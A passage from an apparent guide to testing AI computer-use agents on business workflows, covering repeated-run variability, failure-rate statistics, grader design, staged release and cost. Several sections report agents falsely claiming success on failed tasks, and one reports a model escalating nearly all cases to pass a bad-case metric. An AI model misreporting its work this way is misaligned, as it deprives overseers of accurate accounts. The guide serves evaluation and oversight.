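Real models differ in this way too. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, which each model attempted five times using code instead of a screen. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both averaged 64%, but Claude Opus 5 was right all five times on 54% of the questions and Gemini on 41%. Gemini answered 81% of the questions correctly at least once, so its result varied between attempts on about 40% of them.

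The gap between these two models is about ten questions, so some of it could be luck. The top three places are even less certain. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.5 by about three questions (54% to 50%). Even if the models differed on only those three questions, one or the other would lead by three by chance one time in four.

### Repeated runs of computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied variation between repeated runs on OSWorld in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The outcome therefore varied between runs on roughly two tasks in five.

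These results also show that the agent's chance of success varies greatly between tasks. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed ten times in a row on fewer than 1% of them, far below the observed 36%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2% over three runs and completed 61.2% of the tasks in all three. The other 9 points must come from tasks it completed only once or twice, so between 13.5% and 27% of the tasks had mixed results. By the standard formula for variance, chance differences between runs account for 22–43% of the variation in single results, and differences between tasks account for the rest. Running the whole benchmark five times instead of once would therefore narrow the margin of error for predicting performance on other tasks by only 9–19%.

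Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tested whether randomness in how a model chooses its words was one cause of the inconsistency. They removed this randomness from three small models and ran each task three times. The share of tasks completed in every run rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still failed some tasks that they had completed in another run.

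For three stronger models, the team changed the surroundings or the instructions. The table gives the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 in Agent S3's setup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
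| Up to five retries, with no explanation of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Cosmetic changes lowered Claude's score by 5.5 points, although the work stayed the same. A company whose software looks slightly different from day to day may therefore get less consistent results than those from a benchmark that restores the same snapshot before every run.

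Clearer instructions helped all three models, and for GPT-5 they worked slightly better than retries without an explanation. But the team wrote the instructions using OSWorld's scoring scripts, so they also revealed what the grader checked. The explanations given after failed attempts drew on the grader's results too. The gains therefore show how far ambiguity lowers scores on OSWorld, and they are larger than a company should expect from rewording its requests. A written procedure that states exactly what counts as finished might produce similar gains.

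### Consistency as a separate measure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of consistency that doesn't depend directly on how often an agent succeeds. If p_t is now the observed success rate on task t over several runs, their outcome consistency is

average of (2p_t − 1)² over all tasks.

A task contributes 1 to the measure if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Over many runs, agent A from the example above would score 1 and agent B would score 0.36. An agent that fails every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

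The team tested 15 models with five runs per task on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out 24 other airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the team had turned off random word choice wherever the models allowed it. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to do a task and don't always use the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

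With only five runs, this measure makes erratic agents look better than they are. An agent with a true 50% chance on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2, because five attempts often split unevenly by chance and can never split exactly in half. The low scores are therefore, if anything, too high.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Overall reliability combines a model's consistency, its ability to cope with faults and rewording, and its ability to judge its own chance of success. The newest models they tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the trend may have changed since. They used one scaffold per benchmark, and neither benchmark tests how well models use office software through its screen.

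### Failures that repeat

Retrying a task wastes money if the agent fails it every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, groups its tasks by the decision they call for. In the "divert" group, the best agent got every decision right in all three attempts on 11% of the tasks, and 11 of the 13 agents did so on none. In the "stop" group, whenever GPT-6 Astra got a task right in one attempt, it got it right in all three.

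Item-by-item scores from Artificial Analysis's office test show that, for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much.

The same figures show that retries could help more than that conclusion suggests. Between 46% and 71% of the losses were on items that the model got right at least once, so a perfect way of picking the best answer for each item could recover them. To pick the right answer, a company would need its own check on the saved file, because of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limits.

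## Testing an agent on an organisation's own workflows

Published scores can help a company narrow its choice to two or three agents, but they don't cover its own forms, approval rules and half-finished records. The company has to test the agents on its own work to find out how they handle these. The steps below are in the order a company would take them.

### Choosing workflows and cases

The company first lists the workflows it might hand over, how often each one comes up, and what an unnoticed error would cost. That cost determines the highest failure rate the company can accept, which determines how many cases it has to test. The table gives invented figures for a finance department.

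| Workflow | Cases a month | Result of an unnoticed error | Highest acceptable failure rate | Test cases needed, if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims | 2,000 | an employee gets the wrong amount | 5% | 59 |
| Supplier invoices | 900 | a late or double payment | 2% | 149 |
| Changes to suppliers' bank details | 60 | a payment goes to a fraudster | 1% | 299 |

The test cases should come from real records. A simple and fair method is to pick them at random from everything staff received over a full business cycle, because the end of a quarter brings different work from the middle. Using only cases that closed without trouble makes the agent look better than it is, because it leaves out problems such as a claim with a missing receipt or an invoice that went back to the supplier twice. Trouble-free cases are tempting to use because they have complete records and an obvious right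 answer. A company can add extra exceptions, as long as it weights them by their real share of the work when it calculates an overall rate.

In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 852 test tasks this way from an archive of workplace sessions. They recovered the files each session needed and rewrote the requests so that a new agent could start from them. A company that does the same must also remove the finished work from anything the agent can search, to avoid the leaks described earlier.

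Old records don't cover every case. In the pilot of an IT-support agent described in *VIGIL* (2026), only 60 of 153 live sessions had a similar past case on file. Written requirements have gaps too. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns the needs of seven companies into 94 test tasks and warns that such requirements contain constraints an outsider can't see. The staff who do the work should therefore read the test cases and add the rules that nobody wrote down.

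### How many cases a rare failure needs

If an agent fails with probability p and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes every test case without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.) With no failures in 30 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, a company needs about 300 cases without a failure. If one case fails, it needs 473 cases in total, and if two fail, 628. The company should set the number of cases before testing, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually succeed by luck.

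Even a good agent will often miss this standard. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure. A single failure in 300 is therefore inconclusive. The agent may still be within the permitted rate, but its true failure rate could be as high as 1.6%.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for approving an agent for one specific workflow. The procedure counts repeated runs of a case as a single case and keeps cases together if they share a customer or a site. A company that runs 100 invoices three times each, with no failures, can therefore claim a failure rate below about 3%, rather than the rate below about 1% that 300 separate invoices would support.

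Pooling results from several workflows can hide one that fails often. Suppose the finance department tests an agent on 300 cases, sampled in proportion to each workflow's volume, and only six are changes to bank details. If the agent gets 30% of those changes wrong and everything else right, its overall failure rate is 0.6%, and there is a 12% chance that it will get all six test cases right. The department could truthfully report a failure rate below 1% while the agent entered 18 wrong bank accounts a month.

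Each workflow therefore needs its own sample. At 60 changes a month, 299 cases take about five months to accumulate, and the oldest may follow rules that no longer apply.

### Fixing the set-up and writing the graders

Before the test, the company records the model version, the agent settings discussed earlier, and the release and configuration of the business software. The agent's test account needs the same permissions the agent will have in live use. If they are wider, the agent may complete tasks that it couldn't complete at work, and if they are narrower, some of the damage the agent could do won't show up in the test.

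Chatrath and colleagues divide the cases into two sets. The team adjusts the agent and its review rules on one set, then runs the other set without changing anything. The agent passes only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate reaches the target, which is stricter than requiring the average to reach it. If the team changes anything after seeing the results on the second set, it needs new cases.

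The graders should check the records the agent leaves behind. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from a customer-service agent at the food-delivery company Keeta. A case passes only if the agent took the required steps, did nothing the rules forbid, and left the business records in the right state. A refund counts only if the system carried it out, whatever the agent told the customer. If there are several legitimate ways to reach a goal, the grader accepts any of them.

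A developer who writes a grader by watching one agent succeed can easily make it accept only that agent's route. The script may require the same menu path or file name and reject another agent's correct work. The company can catch this by having two employees independently judge a sample of passes and failures from at least two agents, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If they check 60 passes and find no mistakes, probably fewer than 5% of all passes are wrong.

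Employees sometimes reject an agent's work even though it is correct. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, studied why staff at the company T-Tech rejected an agent's suggestions. About 37% of the rejections were due to personal preference or optional steps. A form that offers only "accept" and "reject" would record these as errors, so it should have a third choice for work that is correct but not how the employee would have done it.

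### Running the test and recording more than success

The agent then works through the cases in a copy of the business system, with payments and outgoing mail disconnected. The tester restores the copy before each run and repeats each case several times to see whether the results are consistent. Besides whether the agent succeeds, the tester should record the following.

To find harmful changes, a company can use a script to compare all its records before and after a run and list every difference, including those outside the task. It can then count harmless stray edits separately from harmful ones, such as a deleted supplier record.

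An agent can keep its error rate low by handing work to a human. Jiang and colleagues trained an experimental version of their agent that transferred customers to a human in its first turn. Its rate of confirmed bad cases was 1.88%, slightly lower than the released version's 1.97%, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

Agents with nearly the same success rate can also need different amounts of supervision. In a test of hospital record audits, Chatrath and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Audits went to a human reviewer when the agent stated low confidence. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. These review rates depend on an assumption about how often reviewers are right, which a company would have to measure for itself.

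**Human time.** *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns against reading a success rate as the share of labour an agent removes. Let q be the share of cases that go to a person, h_E the time each of these takes, h_R the time to review an ordinary case and h_W the average rework per case. The human time per case is then roughly

q × h_E + (1 − q) × h_R + h_W.

Suppose staff used to spend 10 minutes on each case. The agent now handles 80% of cases, each with a two-minute review. The remaining 20% take staff 25 minutes each because they are the hard ones, and rework averages half a minute per case. The average is now 1.6 + 5 + 0.5 = 7.1 minutes per case, a saving of 29%. Someone also has to maintain the agent, which reduces the saving further.

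**Running time and cost** can differ widely between agents with the same score. On Artificial Analysis's office tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra took an estimated 1.9 minutes per task, while Claude Opus 5.5, which scored equally well, took 7.8. These estimates count only the time the model spends generating output, so a company should also time complete runs, which include waiting for slow pages.

### Failures the agent doesn't report

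An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for checking the records. In the Artificial Analysis test, agents reported the work as done in 87% of the finished attempts that lost points. Many of the resulting files were mostly correct, but the agents' reports would not have shown which cell to check. Misread screens caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined in detail, and an agent is unlikely to report a misreading it hasn't noticed.

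*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-Bench for the same problem. The agents claimed to have completed the task in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, about one claim in nine was false. The agents made the claim in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check whether the service worked. An independent check may discourage false reports, although telecom also differs from airline and retail in other ways.

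Advani tested whether a second AI model could read the conversation and separate false claims of success from real successes. Five models were tried with several kinds of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored 0.83 on new tasks, which makes it useful for deciding which runs a person should check first.

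Coding agents have the same weakness. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Such a report multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.4 (73/52), which would raise a 50% chance of success to 58%.

An agent does better if it reopens the record after saving it. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents that relied on an out-of-date way of using a tool. When an agent made the outdated change and never read back the result, it failed in 183 of 184 runs; when it did read back the result, it succeeded in 94 of 97. The agents chose whether to check, so the runs with a check may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to justify requiring the check.

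### Working beside staff, then release in stages

After the tests in the copy, the agent handles new cases at the same time as staff but can't change live records, an arrangement often called shadow mode. One way to do this is to send each incoming case to the copy as well, let the agent finish it there, and compare its result with the employee's. Where the results differ, someone who doesn't know which is the agent's should judge both, because employees make mistakes too.

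Shadow mode reveals problems that a prepared test set misses. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and unreported corrections by employees. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which covers AI systems that control robots, isolated tests found 60% of the faults that upgrades had introduced, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Some of those faults appeared only under live timing, which could also affect office software when two people edit a record at once.

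Borovkov and colleagues describe a staged release at T-Tech. The company first recorded how its staff worked, typically for a week or at least one business cycle. The agent then began to propose actions, and it could carry out harmless steps such as navigation on its own, but a person had to approve anything that affected the customer. In the last stage, a second model estimated how likely each important action was to be correct, and the agent went ahead only if the estimate was high enough. T-Tech set that threshold so that staff would accept a target share of the automated actions, for example 90%, although that share would be far too low for changes to bank details.

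The company should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the agent, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends for limited releases. If the agent's failure rate really were 1%, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more failures in the first 100 live cases. A finance department could therefore agree to withdraw the agent if it fails four times in those 100 cases, or as soon as it pays a wrong account.

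### How well test results predict live results

Many companies that run agents do not have a test of this kind. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Fifteen of the teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give some users one version and the rest another. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, though only 31 respondents answered that question. The survey also found that 39% compared the agent with software or staff doing the same job without it.

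Of the 27 AI product companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, 17 had little confidence that model updates improved their products, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 7 had no explicit criteria for success.

Few studies report both test results and live results for the same version of an agent. Jiang and colleagues report both for six versions of Keeta's customer-service model, which the company built to replace GPT-5.4. Each version answered real customers for one to two weeks while GPT-5.4 answered others. In the table, the combined score is the average of the pass rate and 100 minus the bad-case rate. The last column shows the difference in the share of customers who gave four or five stars.

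| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Combined score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 93.3 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 94.4 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 94.9 | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 95.4 | −3.1 |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 95.5 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 96.1 | +1.7 |

The pass rate alone correlated only weakly with live satisfaction (rank correlation 0.37). The combined score did better, at 0.83, and only about 3% of random orders would match satisfaction that well. But each version built on the one before, so almost any measure that rose over time would have correlated with satisfaction. From V0 to V1, every test measure improved, yet the live gap widened by 3.4 points. Some of that widening may be chance, since few customers left ratings in the early periods. The leads of V4 and V5 over GPT-5.4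 could also easily be due to chance. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure, because a customer may be satisfied with a refund that the rules don't allow.

The T-Tech agent is closer to a computer-use agent because it operates the controls of business software, but it reads a text description of the screen. On recorded sessions, it chose the same action as the employee, with the same details, 65% of the time. In live use, staff accepted 85–92% of its proposed clicks, transfers and closures, but only 51% of its messages to customers. The recorded test probably understated the agent's usefulness, because it usually counted valid actions as wrong if they differed from the employee's. The live figures cover only actions that needed approval, so they aren't directly comparable with the 65%.

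Borovkov and colleagues then compared groups of about 15,000 customers. With the agent, staff spent 139 seconds per customer instead of 227, a fall of 39%, and 45% of sessions needed no employee. Blind ratings showed no significant difference in how correctly the two groups' problems were resolved. This is good evidence that the agent saved time, which a pass rate on recorded sessions could not have shown.

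Other deployment reports are harder to interpret. *VIVID* (2026) describes an agent that processed 2,375 orders in three months at a tourism company, with fewer than 1% containing errors at the end. Because people were involved before the errors were counted, that figure doesn't show how often the agent alone was right. It also comes from an earlier version of the agent than the one in the paper's controlled tests. *Eluna* (2026) covers a warehouse agent that handled about 8,000 alerts. Expert reviewers found that it followed the written procedures correctly, and traced the remaining errors to gaps in those procedures and to bad data. A company that finds the same pattern would gain more from rewriting its procedures than from buying a better model.

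### Repeating the test after updates

A test result applies only to the versions tested. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. The business software and the company's rules also change. Keeta regenerates its simulated cases whenever a procedure changes, and Jiang and colleagues caution against comparing scores from before and after such a change. If the test environment still uses last year's approval limits, an agent could pass with decisions that break the current rules.

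Repeating a full test after every update is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines how much of a test a company can skip. It studies an agent that Meta uses to answer questions about data. The agent has tens of thousands of monthly users and doesn't operate a screen. Its main benchmark has 519 questions written by the company's analysts, and one run takes about three hours. The study used the first 287 of 574 past runs, collected over 52 days, to choose smaller sets of questions, and the other 287 to test how well those sets predicted the full score.

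The method that Meta adopted picks questions by difficulty. It assumes that run r passes question i with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_r − β_i)),

where θ_r is the agent's ability in that run and β_i is the question's difficulty, both estimated from past results. To choose 100 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by difficulty, cut the list into 100 nearly equal groups and took the middle question from each. Each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group.

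The table shows the average error, in percentage points, relative to the score from all 519 questions in the same run. The adaptive method chooses each new question based on the answers so far. The last column shows the error when the original agent's question set is used unchanged on 299 runs of five other agent families.

| Questions run | Random choice | Chosen by difficulty | Adaptive | Chosen by difficulty, five other families |
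|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.37 | 2.81 | 4.18 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 1.49 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 1.21 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The adaptive method was the most accurate, but Meta chose the fixed sets because they are simpler. All the questions can run at the same time, and developers can compare individual answers from one version to the next. The fixed sets also need few past results. With results from a single day (14 runs), the error at 200 questions was 1.45 points, compared with 1.43 for the full four weeks.

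The fixed sets generally worked for the other agents, even though those agents used different tools and scaffolds. With 200 questions, the error was 1.49 points, compared with 1.86 for randomly chosen questions. But in one family, the rank correlation between the 200-question scores and the full scores was 0.50, lower than the 0.62 from random questions. All the agents took the same benchmark, so the study doesn't show that questions chosen for one kind of work would suit another.

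These errors are small partly because the smaller set is part of the full test. At 400 questions, it supplies more than three-quarters of the full test's answers. She and Lin didn't measure how often a reduced test would miss a real decline, and with an average error of 1.43 points, a one-point drop could easily go unnoticed. They recommend choosing the questions again after any major change and running the full benchmark from time to time.

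A reduced test is least suitable for detecting rare, costly failures. Even if the agent passes all 200 questions, its failure rate on similar work could still be 1.5%. The finance department could use a small set of expense claims to check an ordinary update, but it would need all 299 cases for changes to bank details.

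## Deciding what each score can justify

Basing a decision on a benchmark score requires six assumptions. The table lists them for a company that has seen an agent score 85% on a benchmark and wants it to process supplier invoices.

| Assumption | What has to be true | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent | The company will run the model, scaffold and settings that earned the 85% | The tested agent could run code, but the company allows only a browser |
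| Similar tasks | The benchmark's tasks resemble the company's invoices | The company must also match each invoice to a purchase order |
| Valid scoring | A pass means that the work was right | The grader doesn't check for duplicate payments |
| No undue exposure | The agent had no unfair advantage on the test | The developer tuned the agent on the test tasks |
| Enough precision | The true rate is close enough to 85% for the decision | The score comes from 40 tasks |
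| Acceptable consequences | The company can live with the remaining failures | Some failures pay the wrong supplier |

A decision is only as well supported as the weakest of these assumptions, and often less well. Suppose the company is 95% sure of five of them but only 60% sure that the tasks are similar. The chance that all six hold can't be above 60%. If the doubts are independent, it is

0.95⁵ × 0.60 = 46%.

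Even if a much larger benchmark removed all doubt about precision, the figure would rise only to 49%. The company would learn more by reading 20 of the benchmark's tasks and comparing them with its own invoices.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts doubts about scores into internal validity (whether high-scoring agents really are capable) and external validity (whether that capability carries over to the place of use). The same benchmark setting can raise either doubt. For example, a limit on how much text an agent may generate can make its score a poor measure of the model. The score may still fairly measure the model under that limit, but then buyers have to ask whether their own limit will be the same. The paper also warns that deployers tend to take a high score to mean an agent is ready for use, although a single local obstacle can make a capable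 agent useless. An agent that can't get past a company's login page, for instance, can't complete any of that company's invoices.

### Official guidance

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It states that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

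A companion publication, AI 800-3, deals with precision. NIST's *New Report*, the February page that summarises it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer almost always needs generalised accuracy, because its own work will not consist of the benchmark's questions, but even that figure covers only work similar to the benchmark's.

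NIST warns readers of its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests models on hidden data, not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. In August it released a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that want to build an assessment around their own objectives. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, does not cover how to interpret results and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

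None of the NIST announcements gives a score above which an agent is ready for use. The closest figure comes from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which researchers argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work that a person checks but inadequate for full automation. They ask that every published claim specify which of these two uses it supports.

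### Which evidence supports which decision

Some decisions don't need all six assumptions to hold. A company that only wants a list of models to try can tolerate a doubtful match between tasks, because a mistake would waste a few days of testing. The table rates three kinds of evidence for six common decisions.

| Decision | General benchmark | Specialised benchmark | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
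| Shortlisting models | good for finding a leading group | better on the same software, worse on other software | too expensive for a long list |
| Choosing between complete products | weak, except as a tie-breaker | useful if the software and set-up match | strong |
| Ruling an agent out | only if it fails short, easy tasks | only after trying better instructions | strong |
| Starting a supervised trial | enough | enough, and helps to choose the workflow | useful but not essential |
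| Allowing unattended work | insufficient | insufficient | essential, with monitoring afterwards |
| Forecasting savings or staffing | insufficient | insufficient | only if it measures staff time |

A general benchmark can help a buyer shortlist models by separating a leading group from the rest, but it often can't rank the models within that group. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort on 50 OSWorld tasks. Fifteen combinations, built on six models, scored between 87.6% and 91.6%, a difference of two tasks. A buyer should treat those six models as tied and use a harder test, price or speed to choose among them.

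A specialised score might seem the better guide for any business buyer, but that depends on whose software the suite covers. The variance estimates from Hardy and colleagues, given earlier, allow a rough calculation. Suppose a buyer can see results on 100 tasks, either all from one narrow suite or spread over nine different benchmarks. The variance of models' ability on one particular kind of work is 0.61 + 0.27 = 0.88, of which 0.61 carries over to other kinds. The measured results have a total variance of 1.35 for the narrow suite and 0.84 for the broad set. The correlation between the test results and models' ability on the buyer's software is then

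- narrow suite, same software: 0.88 / √(1.35 × 0.88) = 0.81
- narrow suite, different software: 0.61 / √(1.35 × 0.88) = 0.56
- broad set, software not in the set: 0.61 / √(0.84 × 0.88) = 0.71.

A company that uses Salesforce should therefore give more weight to a Salesforce suite, while one that uses an unusual warehouse system would do better with broad results. The calculation probably exaggerates the advantage of broad results for the second company, because it assumes that two business platforms differ as much as web research and scientific programming do. It also uses no data from desktop or business-platform benchmarks. OSWorld is a single benchmark with one style of grading, so it is broad only to the extent that its applications make different demands.

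A published ranking of complete products is fairly reliable for similar tasks (see the section on variation), but buyers seldom install a product exactly as the vendor tested it. They remove the code tool, connect a different mailbox or choose a cheaper model. If two products score within a few points of each other on the buyer's platform, the buyer should choose based on the local test.

A low score justifies ruling an agent out when the tasks are easy and the agent had everything it needed. Agents tested on specialised suites often lack something they need. For example, an agent may not have been told where a company keeps its approval rules, and a new employee without that information would fail too. Demonstrations helped Claude Sonnet 4 considerably on the Salesforce tasks, and a buyer's written procedures could provide some of the same help.

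Changing the scaffold can also raise a low score, though not predictably. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% on OSWorld when Aggarwal and colleagues connected it directly and 75.6% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At medium effort, it scored higher when connected directly (75.6%) than inside Codex (67.6%).

The easiest way to find out whether missing instructions are the problem is to rerun about 20 cases the agent failed, this time with the written procedure a new employee would get. If the agent still fails all 20, the procedure is unlikely to fix more than 14% of such failures, and the buyer can drop the agent. A buyer could have dropped OpenCUA-7B sooner, since demonstrations barely helped it.

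In a supervised trial, a person approves every action before it takes effect, so misjudging the agent wastes staff time but does little other harm. A respectable score on either kind of benchmark is enough to justify such a trial. The specialised benchmark also shows where to begin. A hospital that had seen Claude Opus 4.6 do far better on equipment orders than on refused claims would sensibly begin with the orders.

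**Allowing unattended work** is the decision public scores help with least, because it depends on rare failures in one company's records. Some recent agents at least fail predictably. In five runs of the same 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low effort earned full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six. If that pattern held at work, a company could hand over only the cases the agent always completes, but it would have to identify them by testing the agent on its own cases, and keep checking after release. According to a NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), demand for such monitoring is growing, while best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage.

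**Forecasting savings or staffing.** A success rate doesn't measure staff time (see the section on local tests). *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) cites a workplace study in which employees with AI tools took on more tasks and had more fragmented days instead of gaining free time. A staffing plan needs evidence like T-Tech's comparison of staff minutes per customer with and without its agent. That comparison supports a forecast for the customer-support work it covered, but not for a company's accounts department.

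### How time and cost change the best choice

Most leaderboards rank agents by score alone. Aggarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built cua-speedrun in September 2026 to measure every agent's speed and cost under the same conditions. The agents work from screenshots on identical virtual machines. The clock starts when an agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit, so setup time doesn't count. To save money, the team used 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks and 52 of 63 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, chosen to reproduce the pattern of scores on the larger sets.

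The table gives average results per task. Scores include partial credit, and costs cover only the model.

| Model and reasoning effort | OSWorld: score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0: score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% | 21 min | $8.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6% | 101 s | $0.64 | 75.0% | 15 min | $7.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 |
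| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 min | $1.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 23 min | $10.01 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 80 min | $5.63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 61.6% | 264 s | $0.08 | 34.0% | 25 min | $0.39 |

For short tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort is the obvious choice. It matches GPT-6 Astra's best score in the same time for less than a sixth of the price, which would save about $600 on 1,000 tasks. Price matters a great deal because the work is worth so little. A person at $40 an hour would do the median OSWorld task for about $1.24, so paying $0.71 per task for Astra uses up more than half of the possible saving, even before the cost of checking the result.

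On long workflows the same Gemini setting scores less than half as much as Astra. Raising Gemini's effort to medium adds almost 25 points, and the buyer then has to decide whether Astra's further 17 points are worth another $5.26 per workflow. If each missing point leaves a proportional share of the work for a person, Astra is the better buy whenever the whole workflow would cost more than

$5.26 / 0.17 = $31

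in staff time. At the median of 1.6 hours given earlier, a workflow costs $64 at the same wage, so Astra wins comfortably. (The calculation flatters partial work. A person who inherits a half-finished expense claim may have to start again.)

A buyer can't work out the cost per task from a price list. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, scored 33.6% on OSWorld at low effort and took 492 seconds per task. At medium effort it scored 57.6%, took 268 seconds and cost less than half as much, because it stopped repeating actions that hadn't worked. Aggarwal and colleagues advise starting at low or medium effort and raising it only if that measurably improves results on tasks like the buyer's own.

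### When is it worth checking the agent's work?

Suppose a company handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month and a local test puts the agent's success rate at 90%. All the other figures are invented but plausible:

- Staff take 15 minutes to process an invoice, which costs $10, and make no costly errors.
- One agent run costs $1.
- A review takes six minutes, costs $4 and finds 90% of the errors.
- Staff redo every failure that the agent reports or a reviewer finds, at $10 each.
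- An undetected error costs $100.

The answer depends heavily on how many of its failures the agent reports. One assumption is 10%, close to Artificial Analysis's finding that 13% of flawed attempts at its office tasks included some admission of limits. The other is 70%, which would require an agent much better than most at recognizing its own failures. Princeton University researchers found that most agents can't predict which tasks they will complete and which they will fail, though the data ends with models from late 2025.

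Let F be the number of failures a month and q the share the agent reports. The company reviews a share x of the remaining cases, and these contain a share y of the unreported errors. The monthly cost in dollars is

1,000 + 10qF + 4x(1,000 − qF) + 10 × 0.9y(1 − q)F + 100 × (1 − 0.9y)(1 − q)F.

The terms are the agent's runs, reported failures, reviews, errors that reviewers find, and errors that nobody finds. In a random sample, y equals x. A company can do better by reviewing risky cases, such as large or foreign-currency invoices. The "risk-based" row assumes that the riskiest 30% of cases contain 70% of the unreported errors.

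| Monthly cost | 10% reported: 85% success | 90% | 95% | 70% reported: 85% success | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
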